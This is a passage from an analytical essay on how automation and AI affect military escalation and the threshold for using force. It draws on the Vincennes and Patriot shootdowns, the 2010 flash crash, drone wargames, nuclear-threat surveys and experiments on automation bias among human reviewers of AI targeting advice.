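Five years later, an American crew misread instruments that were correct. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks many targets at once and guides missiles to them. The crew first detected the airliner seven minutes and five seconds before the decision to fire, according to the US Department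 of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided. He was occupied with the gunboats for most of that time and had less than a minute to make the decision.

Early on, an operator picked up a radio signal of a kind that Iranian F-14 fighters used. He had to adjust the equipment by hand to keep it pointed at the airliner, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Once the crew believed an F-14 was coming, a petty officer called out that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, although his own display showed it climbing. Rogers's adviser on air defence passed the warning on without checking the display in front of him. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under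 stress rejects information that doesn't fit what he already expects. Rogers had refused his adviser's request to fire at 20 miles, but he gave the order at nine miles. The missiles killed all 290 people on board, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

Senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, had come from a military airfield, had not answered repeated warnings and could have attacked even from its true height. If Crist was right, a quick check of the altitude on a screen might have saved the airliner, but if Crowe was right, the crew needed more time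 or better means of identifying the aircraft.

The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired on it, according to *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, an account published by the Iran Chamber Society.

The Vincennes case gives some support to the hope that AI could reduce human error in a crisis. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) describe workshops at the RAND Corporation on software that would advise leaders in a nuclear crisis. They suggest that a proven adviser could reduce human error, but participants disagreed about using one, and many worried that an enemy could hack it or feed it false data. On the Vincennes, software that announced that the aircraft was climbing might have contradicted the petty officer. But Crowe proposed something much simpler. He suggested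 adding a label reading "ascending" or "descending" to the captain's large screens, which could not show altitude in real time.

In this case, the ship's high cost worked against restraint, because Rogers risked losing the ship and its crew if he waited to fire. After an attack on another American warship, the Stark, the Navy had told captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait until someone shot at them.

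### A missile battery that fired by itself

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The engineering psychologist John Hawley recalls that when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how that changed in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for a person to approve every step, so crews switched to automatic. There were stories of friendly aircraft narrowly escaping, but the Army saw mainly success. It then let less experienced operators run the system with less training.

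In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base. The Patriot computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were too broad for Iraq. The jet's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

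The crew had about a minute. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they launched. Both airmen died. The British inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. A short delay would therefore probably have saved both men, even if the operators had contributed no insight. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence.

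Commanders then tried to add a pause by leaving the batteries on automatic but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a possible attack. Because the batteries under him were on automatic, his order caused the first available launcher to fire. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on an American F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

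These two errors look common as a share of engagements but rare as a share of flights. American Patriot units had eleven engagements in the war, and two of them hit friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) calls this 18% rate unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that about 60 batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of error could produce a disaster.

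The same board counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot protected. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight confirmed successes and one probable, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. After the loss of the F-18, the Air Force required Patriot crews to get specific permission for every shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for that. Luckily, there were no more missiles to stop, and Patriot did not fire again in that war, so nobody found out what harm the permission rule might have done.

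Of the six cases, Patriot therefore gives the best evidence on the threshold for delegation. Speed made the automatic mode acceptable against ballistic missiles, and crews kept using it where friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. The accidents then led commanders to take the decision back from the system. The weapons were never cheap, so if low cost mattered, it was because inexperienced operators with little training cost less than experts.

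### Five seconds on an exchange

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, recounts from the regulators' report that the program was set to sell at a pace equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold. When a burst of panic selling by others raised the trading volume, the program therefore sold faster.

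High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the contracts at first. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms and similar middlemen never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. Within 13 minutes the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning.

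At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Traders and their programs could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through. The exchange then reopened with an auction, as at the start of a trading day. During the pause, the pressure to sell eased and more buyers appeared, according to the regulators' account in Mother Jones (2010). The price of the E-mini stabilized and had nearly recovered by 3:08. Elsewhere the damage continued for a while. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled many of them.

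A delay clearly helped here, but a machine imposed it automatically under a rule people had written in advance. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that a committee advising the regulators judged that the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Bart Chilton, one of the regulators, called for "deep breath mechanisms" in his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. Cost may have played a small part, since a firm with a selling program needs few traders to sell billions of dollars of contracts.

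Automation may be less to blame for the flash crash than the name implies. The review *What do we know about high frequency trading* compares that crash with those of 1962 and 1987, when markets were less automated and overwhelmed middlemen also made the fall worse. It concludes that high-frequency trading isn't unusually destabilizing, even in extreme conditions.

### Where the comparisons fail

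A flash war is usually compared to a market crash, but the market had an authority that could halt all trading at once. Scharre points out that war has no circuit breaker and nobody who can call a timeout. A missile strike, unlike a trade, also can't be canceled the next morning. In these respects, fast weapons on both sides are more dangerous than fast trading. An army can build pauses into its own systems, as Patriot's commanders tried to do, but the enemy may keep shooting during them. Such a pause is safest when the force can survive a few more hits, and the operators must know exactly which order ends it.

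Another difference between markets and battles makes war look less dangerous. When overwhelmed buyers withdraw from a market, they deepen the crash, which is partly why prices fell so far in 2010. But if armed boats stop shooting when they reach a limit their programmers set, the exchange of fire dies down.

Nuclear weapons were few, expensive and under central control. In the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, two leaders could settle most of the dispute, although one had just lost control of an air-defence battery. Hundreds of platoons may have cheap drones, and a president who wants to stop the shooting has to reach all of them. Some nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use, but those promises do not cover a platoon's drones. Small incidents are therefore more likely than the nuclear record suggests. If drones hit the wrong target once in 20,000 flights and an army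 flies 10,000 a day, it will make such a mistake every two days on average. But each mistake is far less destructive than a nuclear launch, so the danger of immediate catastrophe is lower.

Uncrewed ships and aircraft make the present less dangerous in one respect. With them, Rogers would have had no sailors to protect and Kennedy no pilot to avenge. But removing the crew does not protect the people a ship fires on, such as the passengers the Vincennes killed on Flight 655.

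People made things worse in the U-2 and Vincennes cases, and whole governments did so in 1914 despite having weeks to think. Taking a person out of a decision may therefore lose less than is suggested by the story of Petrov, which people who want to keep a human in the loop often cite. That makes the present look somewhat less dangerous, but a machine won't necessarily do better. Although the Vincennes crew went wrong when their instruments were right, the Patriot crew believed a computer that was wrong about the Tornado.

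The selection of cases also biases the comparison. All the nuclear alarms we can study ended without a nuclear war, and such a war would leave few people able to study the alarm that led to it. Suppose there had been ten alarms as serious as Petrov's, each with a one-in-four chance of leading to war. There would still have been about a 6% chance that all ten ended peacefully, and people might then have credited the officers' calm judgement. A record without war therefore does not show that the risk was small. Human judgement during nuclear alarms may be less reliable than the record suggests, and the danger, then and now, may be greater.

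For air defence, the bias runs the other way. Writers know about the Vincennes and the Tornado because people died. Few people now remember that another American ship, the Halsey, warned off an actual Iranian F-14 the day before the Vincennes fired. Looking only at famous shootdowns makes both crews and machines seem worse than they usually are. Patriot's record is more informative because it includes the flights that returned safely and the missiles that Patriot stopped. It also shows that near misses do not always lead to more caution, since the narrow escapes of 1991 did not make the Army more careful.

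Finally, copies of one AI model may all fail in the same way at once. The crews of the Vincennes and the Sides were watching the same airliner, and only the Sides crew judged it correctly. If both ships had relied on the same software and data, they would probably have made the same mistake. If a system mistakes one harmless aircraft in a thousand for an attacker, requiring a second system to agree cuts the error rate to one in a million, provided their mistakes are independent. The rate stays at one in a thousand if the second system is an exact copy that receives the same data. An enemy who learns how to deceive one copy can also deceive the rest. This makes large fleets running the same software more dangerous than separate human crews, although an engineer who finds the fault can correct every copy at once. Petrov's call to the radar crews is a good model for checking such systems, because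 the radars could not make the satellites' mistake.

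## Wargames and surveys: are people readier to use force when machines take the risk?

Researchers can give several groups of officers the same invented crisis, with a crewed aircraft for some groups and an uncrewed one for the others. Real crises don't allow this comparison, since nobody can rerun the Cuban missile crisis with an uncrewed U-2.

### The same shootdown with and without a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven games of this kind with 28 people who had military experience, half of them in air defence or drone operations. He randomly assigned the participants to teams of three to five. Each team played a planning staff at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

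In the scenario, two fictional neighbours, Katunia and the American ally Dakastan, were in a dispute over territory. A Katunian missile shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage fell inside Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a crewed plane that does similar work, and that its crew of four had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

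| What the teams proposed or discussed | Drone teams | Crewed-aircraft teams |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Going into Katunia for wreckage or bodies | 1 of 4 (only if easy) | 2 of 3 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Worry that retaliation would escalate the conflict | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |

One drone team moved its flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the shootdown. Another threatened sanctions and planned to send fighter jets along with the next drone. The other two drone teams combined protests or patrols with a show of military strength. Of the teams that had lost a crew, two chose to strike Katunian military sites, and one planned to attack any forces that blocked the recovery of the bodies.

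Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven games are too few for ordinary statistics, but luck is unlikely to explain such a clean split. If having a crew made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, random assignment would put all three in the crewed games only one time in 35.

The players' conversations help explain the split. Those who had lost a drone joked about it, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. In the crewed games, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off." But players in both versions spent most of their time discussing consequences. They wanted to prevent the next attack, and most teams worried that doing nothing would make the United States look weak. They disagreed about how strong a response was needed. One drone team settled on the line "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams thought that bombing Katunia might start a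 war that the loss of a machine did not justify.

Even the teams that chose to strike showed restraint. On one team, a cyber operations officer wanted to move forces into position and attack only if Katunia's behaviour didn't change, while an Army officer wanted to destroy a whole company of missile sites. The team compromised on a single site, which an American aircraft would hit from Dakastan's airspace.

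The MC-12 also cost more than the Predator, at about $17 million compared with just over $4 million. This probably mattered little, because the teams that lost an MC-12 talked about the crew and never mentioned the money.

To check the result on more people, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American military officers using a similar scenario. They chose from five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone, even compared with versions in which the pilot of a crewed aircraft survived and was rescued or captured, so a death is not the whole explanation. The officers may have judged the attack by what it could have done to the pilot.

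The games have limits that a larger sample would not remove. Nobody played Katunia, so it could not respond to the players' choices, for example with a counterattack after a strike or another shootdown after a protest. All the players were planning for the American side, and a president has to consider voters as well as military advice. Players also lose nothing if their war goes badly, which may make them bolder than real officials.

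Real governments have been more cautious after losing a crew than the teams in these games were. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) recounts that the United States usually responded to such losses in the Cold War with a strongly worded diplomatic note. When North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States mobilized large forces but did not strike. Kennedy also held back after Anderson's death in 1962. If all three crewed-aircraft teams chose strikes where real governments often don't, the games probably exaggerate how much difference a drone makes, although the direction of the effect may well be right.

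### The shootdowns of 2015 and 2019

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, and sent warships with long-range air-defence missiles to the Mediterranean. It also announced sanctions and took steps to stop Russians from holidaying in Turkey.

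The comparison is unusually close, since the two incidents involved the same countries and were only a month apart. But the jet was lost second, and Moscow may have reacted partly to losing another aircraft so soon. Russia could also deny that the drone was its own, which is much harder to do when a pilot has died. Lin-Greenberg treats this deniability as one way drones limit escalation, because a government that hasn't admitted a loss is under less pressure to avenge it. During the Cold War, the United States generally refused to acknowledge its lost drones, even when its rivals displayed the wreckage publicly.

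Denial wasn't possible when Iran shot down a United States Navy drone in June 2019. The drone cost $130 million, more than seven times as much as an MC-12. President Donald Trump told reporters that nobody had been on board and that a pilot would have made "a big, big difference". The next day he said he had called off airstrikes ten minutes before they were due because they would have been disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

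The 2019 case supports remote-controlled restraint and is good evidence that leaders care more about casualties than about the price of the equipment. But the strikes were close to launching, and they were stopped only because one man changed his mind. None of the drone teams in the wargame came that close to striking, so the wargame probably makes restraint after a drone loss look more dependable than it is.

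### More flights and milder replies

The games and the shootdowns concern what a government does after it loses an aircraft, but the threshold for using force depends on the earlier decision whether to send one. Lin-Greenberg cites research finding that American presidents, national security officials and the public all support sending drones more readily than crewed aircraft.

That preference lowers the threshold for using force only if people approve drone missions that they would have rejected with a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg's 2019 doctoral dissertation addresses this more directly. He asked soldiers and members of the public whether they would start a military operation, varied the kind of force available, and added wargames and case studies of American and Israeli drone flights. He concludes that the spread of drones will make military confrontations more frequent during crises,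 but that they are unlikely to escalate.

More frequent use and milder retaliation can therefore occur together, and whether total escalation rises depends on the number of incidents multiplied by the risk of each one. The opponent also affects the number of incidents, and restraint after one can encourage the next. A government that expects no serious reply has less reason to leave a drone alone, and Lin-Greenberg reports finding this in another wargame, about how players treat a rival's aircraft.

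Restraint may also weaken with repeated losses. Lin-Greenberg expects stronger retaliation once losses begin to hamper a country's military operations, and a country with few drones would reach that point sooner. Cheap drones should delay it, because their owner can replace them. This is one of the few cases in this research where a machine's price may matter as much as its lack of a crew.

### When the machine also decides

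All the drones in these studies spared a pilot the physical risk, but people on the ground still controlled them and decided what to do when one was lost. The restraint in the wargame came from players who had half an hour to weigh a destroyed machine against the danger of war. Software that returns fire makes this comparison only if it is programmed to. An attack by such software is also harder for the other side to interpret, because it may reflect a leader's order, a standing rule or a fault.

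*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future East Asia where both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves later that year.

The American and Japanese players held a naval exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully automatic. China only watched the exercise. Its AI system then sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The move confused the Americans, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare against shipping, during which an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

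Up to this point, nobody had died. The American and Japanese players then decided they had tolerated enough and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China fired missiles at both fleets, killing people, and the fleets withdrew. The game ended there, but the American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

In the wargame, China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had crews in its submarines, while the United States and Japan mostly kept people in charge of decisions and sent machines into danger. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND judged China's arrangement the more dangerous, because decisions come too fast for people to intervene and a government will want to avenge the people it loses. But the other arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China, which could choose when to escalate. Military planners who draw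 that lesson have a reason to delegate more decisions to AI, even if they would rather keep people in the loop.

RAND lists the speed of autonomous systems as a cause of unintended escalation in the game. In the Japanese account, two other causes seem at least as important. The Americans misread the one-ship blockade, and the Chinese players apparently thought it safe to attack ships and aircraft with nobody on board. After a series of losses in which nobody died, people decided to kill the first crew. We would expect this sequence if players hold back when they lose only machines, but become less restrained as those losses accumulate.

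RAND did not run the same game without autonomous systems, so nobody can tell whether the crisis would have gone better with crews on every ship. China might never have attacked a cargo ship with sailors on it. If it had, the United States and Japan might have retaliated much earlier. Both possibilities fit RAND's suggestion that crewed forces may deter an attack better than uncrewed ones, because an attacker has more to fear from killing people than from destroying equipment.

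### Automation as a way to make a threat believable

Some players in RAND's game tried to show resolve by changing how much freedom their systems had. A government may want its opponent to know that no human will be there to reconsider, which is a reason to delegate that has little to do with saving time or staff.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether such a threat works when the weapon is nuclear. An automatic launch system, like the box with the roulette wheel that Schelling imagined, could make a country's threat believable even though carrying it out would ruin the country. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic version, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who would make the final decision.

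In September 2023, the researchers gave 800 people in Britain a story set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. In the first version, President Vladimir Putin warns NATO in vague terms not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Each respondent then read a second version with an explicit nuclear threat. Half read that Putin would decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The others read that an AI system would launch them automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack, and that Western intelligence agencies had confirmed the AI system was on.

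The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Automation added to the effect of the explicit threat. On average, people put the chance of a nuclear launch about 12 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would. The share strongly opposed to crossing the line was 20% with the automatic system and 10.9% without it.

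The wording may have produced part of that gap. Respondents in the automated group read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, which comes close to telling them the threat was certain. The researchers left this sentence out of a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. In October 2024, they gave the revised version to 117 British members of parliament, who each read both kinds of explicit threat. Schwartz and Horowitz report that all three studies gave some evidence that automation makes a threat more believable or more effective, but they call it somewhat inconsistent.

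Members of the public were also more likely to expect an accidental launch when the system was automatic, but the members of parliament were not. If leaders think like those politicians, they may underestimate the danger of the automatic system they are using as a threat, or at least worry about it less than their voters do.

Automation on one side made people on the other side less willing to use force, which is the opposite of what critics of fast machines usually predict. The result is hardly reassuring, because in this scenario that reluctance helped an invader keep the territory it had taken. The effect also depends on the target believing that the system is on. In the scenario, respondents' own intelligence agencies told them it was, but in a real crisis those agencies might not know.

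### What the public accepts

Most recent surveys on military AI ask about delegation, and their results depend heavily on what people are asked to compare. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Opinions shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing such weapons.

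A 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, describes experiments in which support for autonomous weapons rose when researchers presented the weapons as more necessary. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a preprint based on 2,500 American respondents, links support for lethal autonomous weapons to favourable views of AI and to a sense of competition from other countries.

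In the largest of the new surveys, *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey took place in January 2026, with a thousand people each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three of the uses were non-lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. The other three were identifying targets for future airstrikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

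People in every country preferred the non-lethal uses and rated the automatic defence system lowest. But its average score fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive system would have met more principled opposition.

Support for the six military uses of AI taken together was most strongly associated with belief in the benefits of AI for society. Each additional point of that belief went with 0.45 points more support, and each additional point of hawkishness, meaning acceptance of military force, went with 0.17 points more. The moral conviction that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no association with overall support (−0.01). It was associated with lower support for the automatic defence system, at −0.17 on a common scale, compared with 0.74 for belief in the benefits of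 AI.

The result for hawkishness makes such surveys harder to use as evidence about the threshold for using force. People who accept war more readily also accept military AI more readily, but a survey taken at one moment can't show that AI made them readier to accept war. More likely, their views on force came first. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of military uses, by 0.10 per point, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may not want a rival to be the only country that has it, which would fit the Gallup result.

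Experiments can give better evidence about causes than surveys of this kind. In a 2026 study summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues varied what people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China read about an autonomous weapon. Information about targeting risks, such as hitting the wrong target, affected support in similar ways in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect, although critics had suspected that earlier studies found high approval because they had terrorists as targets. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

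In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative sample of Americans, varying how much of the decision a machine made. They set out to measure support for using military force, trust and blame, but their main findings concern only the last two. People thought the system was about as reliable under full machine control as under full human control. But the more autonomous it was, the less they blamed the drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians.

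This could make delegation more likely. If operators are blamed less for civilian deaths when the machine decides, they have a reason to switch to automatic that is unrelated to its accuracy. Whether governments have the same reason depends on who is blamed instead, since voters who excuse the operator may blame the minister who bought the system.

### Opinions and orders

Approving of a weapon in a questionnaire is very different from ordering its use. Answers also change when the question includes a sentence about a rival or the risk of error, and in a real crisis people would hear about both from governments, the military and the press. A peacetime poll is therefore a poor forecast of what the same people would support a week into a war.

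The answers still have some value. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when they learned that the public favoured it. They also cite a comparison of 162 pairs of experiments, in which more than 98% of the effects were in the same direction for officials and the public. But officials and the public tend to differ more on nuclear questions, as in the disagreement over accidental launches.

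Survey answers are most useful as evidence about decisions that take days or longer, such as whether to start a bombing campaign or buy an autonomous weapon. Wargames are better evidence about decisions that take minutes or hours, because players had to argue with one another and agree on a plan. Neither method is much use for studying decisions made in seconds or in the middle of a fight. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes learned of the airliner about four minutes before he decided to fire, and the gunboats occupied him for most of that time. Public opinion could hardly have affected his decision, but it could have affected the rules he was working under, which the Navy had written months earlier, when it had time to consider voters' views.

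## Experiments on human reviewers of AI advice

Many of the fastest decisions fall to people who review a machine's recommendations. For example, an analyst sees a building that software has marked as an arms depot and clicks "approve" or "reject". Whether that click is a decision depends on what the analyst would have done if the software had been wrong. An analyst who approves 95% of recommendations, whether or not they are correct, only spares one building in twenty at random. If the analyst instead approves 95% of the correct recommendations and 30% of the incorrect ones, the review stops the air force from bombing most of the wrongly marked buildings.

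### Too much trust and too little

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the two errors as over-reliance, or accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice.

Both errors can cause deaths, as over-reliance did when a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the Vincennes as an example of under-reliance and says that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian. The official investigation supports only the narrower claim that the ship's displays correctly showed the aircraft climbing.

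People can also over-rely on a machine without thinking much about it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without looking at easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. If a machine recommends a strike, an analyst who approves it without opening the drone video shows the weak form, and one who approves it after seeing children in the video shows the strong form. More time might help the first analyst but probably wouldn't help the second much.

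To tell justified trust from bias, researchers ask people for an answer, give them advice that is sometimes wrong, and ask again. The informative cases are those in which the advice contradicts the first answer:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Justified rejection |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Justified reliance |
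| Wrong | Right | Kept | Under-reliance |

If the AI's advice matches a reviewer's first answer, researchers learn almost nothing about the reviewer's trust in the AI when the reviewer keeps that answer. An experiment in which the advice was always right would also be misleading, because reviewers who followed it blindly would seem to have good judgement.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment of this kind on a military task. Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, a thousand each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each one belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with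 some features hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

In most rounds, participants then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and the researchers randomized whether the advice was right. Participants could change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to trust it most. They combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single score. With other factors held constant, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with middle scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. The fall is less certain than the rise because very few people scored that high. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants got both questions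 in the knowledge quiz fully right.

These percentages combine good and bad changes, so a rate of 25% isn't necessarily worse than 16%. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone that unsure has good reason to listen to an adviser described as extensively tested. People who got every practice round right changed their answers less often than those who got none right. When the advice came from AI, the rates were 18% and just over 25%.

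Participants followed well-tested human advisers more often than well-tested AI advisers, but they followed AI advisers still in training more often than human advisers still in training. Perhaps people expect a partly trained program to be better than a partly trained person.

### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. This time they counted right and wrong advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

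The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. Those shares include rounds in which this mistake was impossible because the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that aversion is much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably far too high. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524), so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct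 advice. The automation bias result doesn't have this problem, because it counts only changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

A commander would find it more useful to know how many of the machine's errors get past the reviewer, including those the reviewer would have made anyway. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the public got 52%. If their first answers in the later rounds were equally accurate, cadets would have agreed with a wrong recommendation 23% of the time before any advice could influence them. Including the 8% who switched, about 31% of wrong recommendations would get past a cadet, compared with about 66% for the public. In both groups, most of these errors would get through because reviewers misidentified the aircraft themselves, and teaching them to distrust the machine wouldn't fix that.

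It isn't clear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, and they were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the instructions described the adviser as well tested, which suggests they paid attention to the adviser's quality. But in the statistical analysis, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores explained who followed wrong advice. The cadets had also chosen a military career and volunteered for the study, and they took the test three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that training made the difference.

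### Soldiers with a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) studied a task closer to military targeting than the survey in which cadets identified aircraft. Researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system used for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would do a lot of collateral damage, and less aversion when the system explained its recommendations.

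An article from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), apparently about the same research, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. More detailed information removed this difference. The article reports no evidence of automation bias, but notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

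These results are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically do what a computer recommends, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes. Suppose a system recommends 100 strikes, ten of them wrong, and a suspicious reviewer approves 60% of both the right and the wrong ones, so six wrong strikes go ahead. If an explanation makes the reviewer less suspicious and approval of both rises to 80%, eight wrong strikes go ahead. The reviewer is now less averse to the system's advice but no better at telling good targets from bad ones. An explanation is useful as a safeguard only if it raises approval of correct recommendations more than approval of incorrect ones.

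### When the reviewer can't check

An earlier experiment by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. The 135 participants saw eight images in succession, for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each image as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then chose whether to fire a missile.

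When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. If they had been equally likely to reverse right and wrong answers, accuracy would have fallen to about 46%, so they did retain some judgement.

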